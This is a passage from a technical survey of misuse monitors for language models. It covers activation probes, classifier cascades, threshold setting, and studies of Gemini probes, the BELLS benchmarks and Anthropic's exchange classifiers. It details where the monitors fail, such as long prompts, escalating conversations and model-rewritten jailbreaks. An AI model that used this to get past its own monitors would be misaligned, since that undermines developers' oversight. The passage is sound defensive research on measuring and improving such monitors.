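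A cascade can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the developer passes the probe's 10,079 alarms to a slower detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. If the two detectors make independent errors, the slower one keeps 72 of the 80 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.8% to 42%, and the slower detector reads only 1% of the traffic, but the cascade misses 28 harmful requests instead of 20.

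The two detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the harmless requests that reach the slower detector are the ones the probe misclassified as harmful. If the slower detector flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would be only 3.5%. A developer therefore has to measure the slower detector's FPR on the probe's false alarms, because its FPR on random traffic is a poor guide to how well the cascade will work.

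Developers can also run two detectors and raise an alarm when either one reacts, which should catch more misuse. If each missed 20% of harmful requests independently, together they would miss only 4%. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with four text classifiers and three activation monitors. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independence predicts. When the combined false positive rate had to stay at 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor.

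### Repeated flags on one account

Several flags on one account should be stronger evidence of misuse than one. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone who sends only harmful requests, so the odds of misuse start at 1 to 9,999. The example probe flags 80% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 80.

| Flags on consecutive requests | Odds of misuse | Probability |
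|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6,400 to 9,999 | 39% |
| 3 | 512,000 to 9,999 | 98% |

The calculation is valid only if it includes the account's other requests. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag and a 26% chance of at least two, so two flags in a hundred requests are much weaker evidence of misuse than two in a row. False alarms also accumulate when an agent is checked repeatedly within a single task. As Gao points out, an FPR of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks.

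However, errors on the same account are rarely independent. A security researcher who analyzes malicious programs can trigger the same false alarm every day. In an extreme case, 1% of harmless accounts belong to such researchers, and the probe flags all of their requests but no other harmless ones. The overall FPR is still 1%, but a harmless account with one flag is certain to get another on its next request. The probability of misuse after two flags is then 0.6%, compared with 39% if errors were independent. This is slightly lower than after one flag, because the probe misses one in five of an attacker's requests but none of the researchers'.

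A different kind of evidence can resolve such a case, though another flag from the same probe can't. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide to its Codex programming tool, says that automated systems may mistake security professionals for attackers and send their requests to a weaker model. OpenAI lets these users regain access by verifying their identity. It also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would keep a false alarm from disrupting the researcher's other work, but checks on single requests can't use the evidence that builds up over an account's history.

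### A threshold for each response

How certain a developer needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is harmful, B the harm that a response prevents if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, but they show how widely the required probability can vary.

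| Response | Cost if mistaken (C) | Harm prevented if correct (B) | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the request | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Slow the answer for another check | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Send it to a human reviewer | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Block the answer | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Ban the account | 200 | 100 | 67% |

With these values, an alarm from the example probe justifies logging and slowing but not human review, because the alarm is correct 0.8% of the time. If the cascade's errors are independent, an alarm that passes it is correct 42% of the time, which justifies blocking the answer but not banning the user.

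These percentages are averages over all alarms, and requests just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than the average alarm. To set the threshold for a response, the developer lowers it until the lowest-scoring flagged requests just reach the required probability of being harmful. One probe can therefore have a low threshold for logging and a much higher one for blocking. Google's weights for false alarms and missed attacks are another way to account for the seriousness of each error when setting a threshold.

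Staff time is a separate limit. A team that can review 500 alarms per million requests can't review 10,079, even if each review would be worthwhile. Gao therefore also describes a simpler approach, in which the developer sets a maximum acceptable rate of false alarms and picks the threshold that catches the most misuse within it.

The harm from a mistaken response also depends on how many people it affects. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company that builds on its models can temporarily lose access if the company's traffic looks suspicious enough. If the company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can cut off just one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole company can lose access because of one person's requests.

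Successful appeals give some idea of how many users are wrongly banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 11% of appeals succeeded. The reversals were a large number of accounts, though only 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and users who appeal probably have better cases than the average banned user. The bans also cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions.

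Reporting a user to the police requires even stronger evidence. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI says its automated system detected an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. After human review, OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A high threshold for reporting can therefore leave the police unaware of a user who goes on to commit an attack.

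### What an early signal adds

A probe's true positive rate includes flagged requests that the model would have refused anyway. The value an early signal adds is the number of harmful cases it catches that refusals and checks on the answer would miss or catch later.

Suppose the model refuses 70 of the 100 harmful requests in the example and answers 30. The probe flags 68 of the refused requests and 12 of the answered ones, so its TPR is still 80%. An exchange classifier catches 15 of the answered requests, including 8 of the 12 that the probe flagged. The probe still raises 9,999 false alarms, and it catches four answered requests that the classifier misses and eight others sooner than the classifier does. Earlier detection matters most when the model is acting as an agent.

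An experiment by Karne supports the example's assumption that the probe does worse on answered requests. Karne varied how directly 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks were worded, keeping the intent fixed, and recorded which ones Gemma-4-31B answered. Each of the seven monitors had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. At each level of directness, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. With the least direct wording, the model answered just over half of the requests. At that level, the activation monitors caught 66% to 71% of the refused requests but only 21% to 24% of the answered ones, although their AUROCs were between 0.83 and 0.92.

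This seems to be because the harm signal itself was weaker in the requests that the model answered. Even at a false positive rate of 10%, half of the answered requests with the least direct wording stayed below the threshold. This is a reason to doubt that the harm signal always stays high when refusal fails, as Zhao and colleagues' results on jailbreaks suggested it might. Training may partly fix this weakness, at least in text classifiers. Karne trained one on several wordings of the same harmful and harmless requests, which raised its detection of answered requests from 24% to 89%.

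Mishra and colleagues split a monitor's gain over the model's own refusals, at an equal number of false alarms, into two parts:

gain = (share answered × share of those flagged) − (share refused × share of those missed).

With typical values for Latent Guard at the last token of the prompt, the gain is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.10. The subtraction applies only if the monitor replaces refusals. A developer who keeps both gains the whole first term, 12% of harmful requests, but also gets the false alarms from both.

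Even the 12% overstates the benefit, because the automatic check counted some refusals as answers. A further check of 135 of the supposed answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Applied at the end of the request, where the signal depends less on refusal, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than the 32% the model itself refused.

### From detection rates to harm prevented

Catching a harmful request doesn't necessarily prevent harm, since the person can try again. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect detecting requests with preventing harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novices who would need weeks of a model's help to cause large-scale harm. It measures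 safeguards by how much they slow these novices down.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. Constant bans would disrupt this test, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever a member would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

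The developer then enters the results into a model of risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards make people spend more time for the same chance of success. If someone can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the delay. Uplift, the model's contribution to risk, is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no AI model available.

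In an invented example, a harmful project needs 100 answers and a person can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. With safeguards, the person has to send 200 requests to get the 100 answers. The developer bans an account after every ten flags, and the person needs six days to replace it. A detector that flags half of the requests leads to ten bans and a delay of 60 days. One that flags a tenth of them leads to two bans and a delay of 12 days. The example also assumes that 100 people try each year and that those who get all the answers succeed 10% of the time.

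| Safeguards | Days needed | People who persist that long (assumed) | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Detector flags 10% of requests | 32 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Detector flags 50% of requests | 80 | 5 | 0.5 |

If 0.2 successes a year would happen without any AI model, the uplift is 3.8, 2.3 and 0.3 successes a year. Multiplying each figure by the damage per success gives the expected harm. If no one responds to a detector's alarms, the detector adds no delay, so in this calculation it prevents no harm, however high its TPR.

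Because people keep finding new ways around safeguards, the developer continues the red-team tests after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, so a correction within a month would be fast enough. The argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

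Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The formula also has no term for false alarms. A developer could bring the uplift close to zero by banning everyone who asks about chemistry, so developers also need to estimate how much mistaken responses harm legitimate users.

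## Tests under deployment conditions in Google's Gemini

Researchers tested most of the probes described so far on short, single requests. A company that runs a public model also receives whole code repositories, conversations that change direction after several turns, and reworded versions of requests it already blocks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes on all of these. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The probes use only the input, so their scores are available before the model writes anything.

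Harmful cyberattack requests are hard for a monitor to detect because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. They also look somewhat like ordinary programming requests, which are even more common.

### Short training prompts, long test prompts

The training set had about 3,200 prompts. None of them were long, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. The test data covered nine situations, four harmless and five harmful:

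| Test data | Contents | Similar data in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests from users of a Google product | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests surrounded by public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions chosen by experts | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations | Conversations that look as if they might turn malicious but never do | Yes |
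| Short attacks | Requests that experts labeled harmful | Yes |
| Long attacks | A harmful request somewhere in a similar mass of code | No |
| Escalating conversations | Conversations that begin innocently and become malicious | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | The short attacks, reworded with published methods | No |
| Automated red teaming | The short attacks, rewritten by another Gemini model | No |

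The test prompts differed from the training prompts even where the training data included a similar type. For example, the ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for testing. This is a stricter test than a random split of the same sources. In Fomin's experiments, random splits made probes look much better than they were.

Rewriting a harmful request can accidentally make it harmless. To account for this, a second model in the red-teaming test compared Gemini's answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. A rewrite counted as a success only if the answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

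The data are still partly artificial, because Google built the long prompts by adding code to short ones, and models wrote the conversations. Apart from the red-teaming check, the results also don't separate requests Gemini would have refused from those it would have answered, so they don't show how much the probes add to the model's own refusals.

### From token scores to one verdict

A probe that reads every token produces thousands or even a million scores per prompt, and the developer needs a single verdict. Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of the n tokens. Four ways to combine them are:

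- **Mean:** (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- **Attention weighting:** Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where the weight aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) depends on the token
- **Maximum:** the highest sⱼ
- **Maximum of rolling averages:** the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens

Here yⱼ is the token's activation vector after a small neural network has processed it, and q is a vector the probe learns in training. Attention weighting lets the probe count some tokens more than others, for example "password" more than "the". Google's version of the fourth method also uses these weights inside each window of ten tokens.

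Suppose the threshold is 2, each token of a harmful sentence scores 10, and every other token scores −1. The sentence has 20 tokens. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the mean is (20 × 10 − 10) / 30, or about 6.3, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same sentence gives

(20 × 10 − 999,980) / 1,000,000 ≈ −1.0,

which is almost exactly the score of a harmless prompt.

Attention weighting helps less than one might expect. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens have a combined weight of 20,000, compared with 999,980 for the harmless ones. The table adds a third case, a harmless prompt of a million tokens in which one word happens to score 10. For simplicity, the rolling averages use equal weights.

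| Method | Short prompt with the sentence | Long prompt with the sentence | Long harmless prompt with one misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention weighting | 10.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

Taking the maximum token score detects the harmful sentence in a prompt of any length, but it also flags the prompt with the misleading word. In a million-token prompt, any one token could cause this error. The rolling average requires several high scores close together, and it is the only method that gets all three cases right. When the average uses attention weights, a single word can still dominate its window if the probe gives it a high weight as well as a high score.

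### What the probes missed

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read the prompt as text and judged whether it was harmful. In the table, the "maximum" column shows a probe that used attention weighting in training and the maximum in testing. The "rolling" column shows the probe they selected for further experiments.

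| | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling (selected) | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
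| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Escalating conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 3.9% | 42.5% | 20.6% |

The results on long prompts show the dilution described in the numerical example. The mean probe missed nearly all of the long attacks and the attention probe missed seven in eight, although both had done reasonably well on short attacks. A developer who tested only short prompts would not have seen this failure. Length is a problem for text monitors too, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model used as a text monitor, missed 55% of the long attacks.

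Taking the maximum solved that problem, but the probe then flagged an unacceptable 44% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe, which uses a rolling average, missed only 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

It helped much less with attacks that unfold over a conversation or that a model has rewritten. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the conversational attacks and more than two-fifths of the rewritten ones, roughly twice as many as Flash did. It may miss conversational attacks because a window of ten tokens can't connect a remark with something the user said three turns earlier, or because it had so few conversations to learn from. The test doesn't separate these explanations.

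Some of the percentages are based on few cases. The test included more than 33,000 short ordinary prompts but only about 60 harmless security conversations, so the selected probe's 11.5% false alarm rate on those conversations represents seven false alarms.

### How the weights set the threshold

These results depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose by minimizing a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. They weighted false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic by 50, rates of missed attacks by 5, and false-alarm rates on hard negatives by 2. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on one set of ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as an increase of one point in misses on one set of attacks, or 2.5 points in false alarms on hard negatives.

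Another company could reasonably choose other weights, which would change the probe's error rates considerably. When Kramár and colleagues also tried a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the selected design's false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The share it missed also rose from 26% to 39% on escalating conversations and from 42% to 70% on automated red teaming.

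The paper also ranks the detectors on the test data by the weighted average. Flash had an overall error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%, which supports the description of the best probes as comparable to Flash. However, the printed values match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the errors are about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe. The probe still looks good given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but Flash's lead is larger than the printed ranking suggests.

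### The cost of training on long prompts

Including long prompts in the attention probe's training data fixed its failure. The probe then missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts.

But training cost 22 times as much. If each token's vector has 5,000 numbers and each number takes two bytes, a prompt of a million tokens produces 10 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. The activations from thousands of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so software has to move data in and out continually. A developer who needs a new probe for every model and every kind of misuse would incur this cost each time.

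The selected probe gets most of the benefit while training only on short prompts. Its design affects the error more than its random starting point does. Choosing the best of 100 starting points typically reduced the overall error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for writing and improving programs with a language model, to search for better designs. It tried about 2,500 and arrived by itself at combinations that use the maximum. The best design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and was statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe in overall performance. The search used feedback from some long prompts, though, so its result is weaker evidence that short training prompts are enough.

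The advantage of the rolling average may be limited to long inputs. On public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design. The Gemini tests also don't cover updates to the model, which include fine-tuning and compression to make it cheaper to run (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026).

### A cascade with two thresholds

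Even the selected probe would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with Flash in a cascade that has a lower and an upper threshold:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat the request as harmless |
| Between the thresholds | Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat the request as harmful |

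With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, a request scoring 0.05 gets an answer without further checks, one scoring 0.5 goes to Flash, and one scoring 0.95 triggers the safeguard immediately. If the probe clears 930 of 1,000 requests and flags 20, only the remaining 50 go to Flash. The probe's own cost is negligible, so for requests of equal length this saves about 95% of the cost of using Flash on everything.

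One way to choose the thresholds is to start by sending every request to Flash, then gradually hand the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring requests to the probe. Each step hands over the requests that add the fewest errors per Flash call avoided. Errors can fall, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. In the main test, for example, Flash raised about twice as many false alarms as the probe on short hard negatives.

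The best cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. It sent only a small share of requests to Flash, reported as 8% in one part of the paper and about 3% in another. The saving is far too large to be due to chance. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the error ranges overlap and the best operating point was chosen using the test results.

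A cascade can't correct a confident mistake by the probe. If a harmful request scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to Flash. This matters most for escalating conversations and rewritten attacks, where the probe alone missed the most. The overall error doesn't measure how many of those missed attacks the cascade catches.

Google has used these findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini. Anthropic has also paired probes with a larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

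### When the whole conversation matters

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared ways to combine token scores and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. These include misuse, but also a patient asking for medical advice, so a high score is not a sign of harmful intent. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labeled six test sets, which included medical records, conversations with tools and collections of harmful requests.

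Attention weighting, the mean, and an average weighted by the scores worked best. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling averages came close to the best methods only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these two methods rely on a few intense tokens and lose the context that determines how much is at stake.

The two studies are compatible because the evidence to be detected is distributed differently in each. When a harmful request sits in a million tokens of unrelated code, averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal. Whether a conversation is high-stakes, however, often depends on all of it. An escalating conversation shares features of both cases, since the last request may look harmless without the earlier ones. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of evidence the monitor must detect before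 choosing a method.

The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of their computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

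Particular words could also cause the probe to make errors. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the word "emergency" was removed.

McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labeled examples from the intended use raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, higher than any of the prompted language models. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, so the gain shows what a developer can expect on familiar traffic but is little evidence of performance if the traffic later changes.

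McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade, but treated the requests whose scores were closest to the median as the uncertain cases. They sent these to a language model and averaged the two scores. For the same accuracy, this often took half or a third as much computation as using the language model alone. Even a weak language model improved the result, which suggests that the two detectors made different mistakes. Karne, by contrast, found that most pairs of monitors tended to miss the same harmful requests.

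The median is a sensible choice only because half of the test cases were high-stakes, which puts it near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare, the median request is a typical harmless one, so the cascade would use its budget to check requests that are clearly harmless. Google's two thresholds don't have this problem, although a developer still has to set them on data with a realistic mix of harmful and harmless requests.

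### Finding the harmful part of a long session

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe maintains a running summary of the conversation and updates it at each token, so the score for a new request can depend on text from many turns earlier. It has about 350,000 parameters.

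The training set is also much larger than Google's, at 52,000 conversations, and the median test conversation is about 19,000 tokens long. Language models divided the conversations into over a million chunks, such as one request or one action, and labeled each chunk separately. A refusal that follows a harmful request could therefore count as harmless. When trained with one label per conversation, the same type of probe was better at detecting that a conversation contained harm but worse at locating it.

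Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. In new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. The chunks include the model's own actions as well as requests, so the 93.1% figure measures how well the probe classifies exchanges more than how well it gives early warning of misuse.

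A second test is closer to an early warning. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks by an outside red-teaming system and checked which successful ones the probe would have flagged by the end of the answer. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most of the flags came before the answer began. But the attacking system never received feedback from the probe, so it could not use that feedback to adapt its attacks.

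The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. A probe using Google's style of attention weighting, retrained on the same data, raised them in 1.62%. The language models flagged at most 0.09%, although they judged each session as a whole while the probes could raise an alarm at any token. Every detector became less accurate as sessions got longer.

The language models also did better on single requests when false alarms had to be rare. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless security questions. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% of the harmful requests but flagged only 0.13% of the harmless questions. A probe trained on long sessions with tools therefore isn't necessarily the best choice for short chat requests.

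Running the probe on a separate graphics processor reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared the model's processors, output fell by 4.8%. The typical wait for the first word also rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the software released no text until it received the probe's score.

### Specialized detectors or general models

The second detector in a cascade handles the difficult cases. Google uses a general model for this, and a benchmark called BELLS seemed to confirm that choice. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialized products with general models that were asked only to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The title refers to an idea in AI research that general methods with more computation tend to beat specialized ones.

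The benchmark contained 990 direct prompts, each harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 versions reworded as jailbreaks. All were single prompts, and none of the detectors were activation probes.

| Detector | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
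| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0% |

(The paper's main table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The values here follow its breakdown by type of harm.)

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same requests when they were worded plainly. Some of the products flagged harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, such as one for a hot chocolate recipe. They had learned what jailbreaks look like, much as some probes learn the form of a benchmark's prompts. NeMo, the best of the five products, used GPT-3.5, an older general model.

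The comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not direct harmful requests. In a blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers reply that a real misuse filter has to handle direct harmful requests too. Half of the overall BELLS score depends on avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5 out of 1. LLM Guard scored 0.70 and GPT-4 scored 0.93.

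Mariaccia and colleagues also compared the general models' judgments with their behavior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgment and response disagreed on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%. These figures include both prompts that the model classified as harmful but answered and prompts that it classified as benign but refused. The first kind of disagreement corresponds to a high harm score followed by compliance, except that the model gives its judgment in text. A developer can therefore catch some misuse by separately asking the same model whether a prompt is harmful, which requires running it twice.

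*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the benchmark's successor, revises the conclusion about specialized detectors. It tested 33 systems, including newer specialized ones. The specialized Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of direct harmful requests, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt, and the general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, taking 0.72 seconds. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms, but the test had only 300 harmless prompts, all of them unambiguous. By the formula in the previous section, zero false alarms in 300 prompts shows a false-positive rate below about 1% on easy prompts.

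General models still outperformed specialized detectors on jailbreaks. The median specialized detector flagged 50.4% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injections, though the general models had been instructed to look for harm, not injections.

Waibl and colleagues also found that newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms than their predecessors but rarely caught more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but detected only slightly more jailbreaks (77.7% compared with 76.6%). If the same holds in a cascade, a stronger second model would mainly reduce false alarms for legitimate users. To miss fewer attacks, the developer would have to improve the probe or lower its first threshold.

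## Measurements from monitors on live traffic

A developer can use a labeled test set to measure what share of known attacks a monitor catches. Live traffic has no labels, so it can't be used for this, but it shows how often the monitor raises an alarm among real users and how much computation it needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a monitor meant to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran the monitor for a month on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, separately, paid people to look for ways past it. "Constitutional" refers to the written rules, or constitution, that language models follow when they generate the monitor's training examples.

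### Reading the answer along with the request

Anthropic's previous system used two text classifiers. One judged the request, and the other judged the answer as the model wrote it, without access to the request. In red-team tests, some requests became recognizable as harmful only after the model had started to answer, and some answers looked harmless without the request.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the growing answer together after each batch of tokens. They used the old kind of input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training, so the new system's advantage should come from the text it receives rather than from a better classifier.

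The red team had to find a single strategy that worked on many questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about such weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red team found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate per query was about half as high in the new system. Four of the old system's vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one found in the new system that did so took 100 hours.

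At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five.

Anthropic added the exchange classifier's later readings because some misuse was not recognizable at the first reading, which corresponds to a score at the end of the prompt pass. This reason matters more here than the size of the change, because the same limit applies to any signal taken before the answer. More training data can't fix a miss if the evidence appears only in the answer.

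A probe might still do better than the old input classifier because it reads the activations of the guarded model, which is usually larger than a separate text classifier and may already represent what the prompt asks for. The paper doesn't test this. If that representation forms only while the model writes its response, no probe on the prompt pass can detect it. In a model that reasons first, it may form during the chain of thought, and a monitor that follows the reasoning could then still raise an alarm before the user receives anything.

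### From text classifiers to a probe

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic first used two text classifiers in sequence. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with newer models and better software, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4.

The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, or 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10). It needed a third as much computation per exchange as the large one but read ten times as many exchanges. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of its share.

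Anthropic had already tried probes for this purpose in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several low-compute monitors for prompts about biological weapons. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and scored them with a version of the AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so the score depends much more on performance at strict thresholds than the ordinary AUROC does.

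| Monitor | Extra computation (share of the guarded model's) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over all tokens | About 0.1% | Worse than a text classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | About 0.1% | Between text classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe on a question about harm added to the prompt | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Guarded model with only its last layer retrained | About 4% | Similar to a text classifier that costs 25% |

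Using the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential.

All of these monitors read only the prompt, partly because prompts make up most of the text that a model processes. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from human red teamers, but the red teamers had attacked other classifiers on other Claude models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe might do worse against someone who targets it directly, because the probe is part of the model under attack.

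### How the production probe works

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* processes the answer as well as the prompt and produces a score at every token. It uses the activations of all layers, joined into one vector, while Google's probes for Gemini use a single layer. About 1.4% of stored attacks got past the probe when it used every layer, and more did when it used fewer. Even an all-layer probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a text classifier with 4 billion parameters. Using every layer also means developers don't have to choose one, a choice on which the probing studies gave conflicting advice.

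During training, each token's score is an average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

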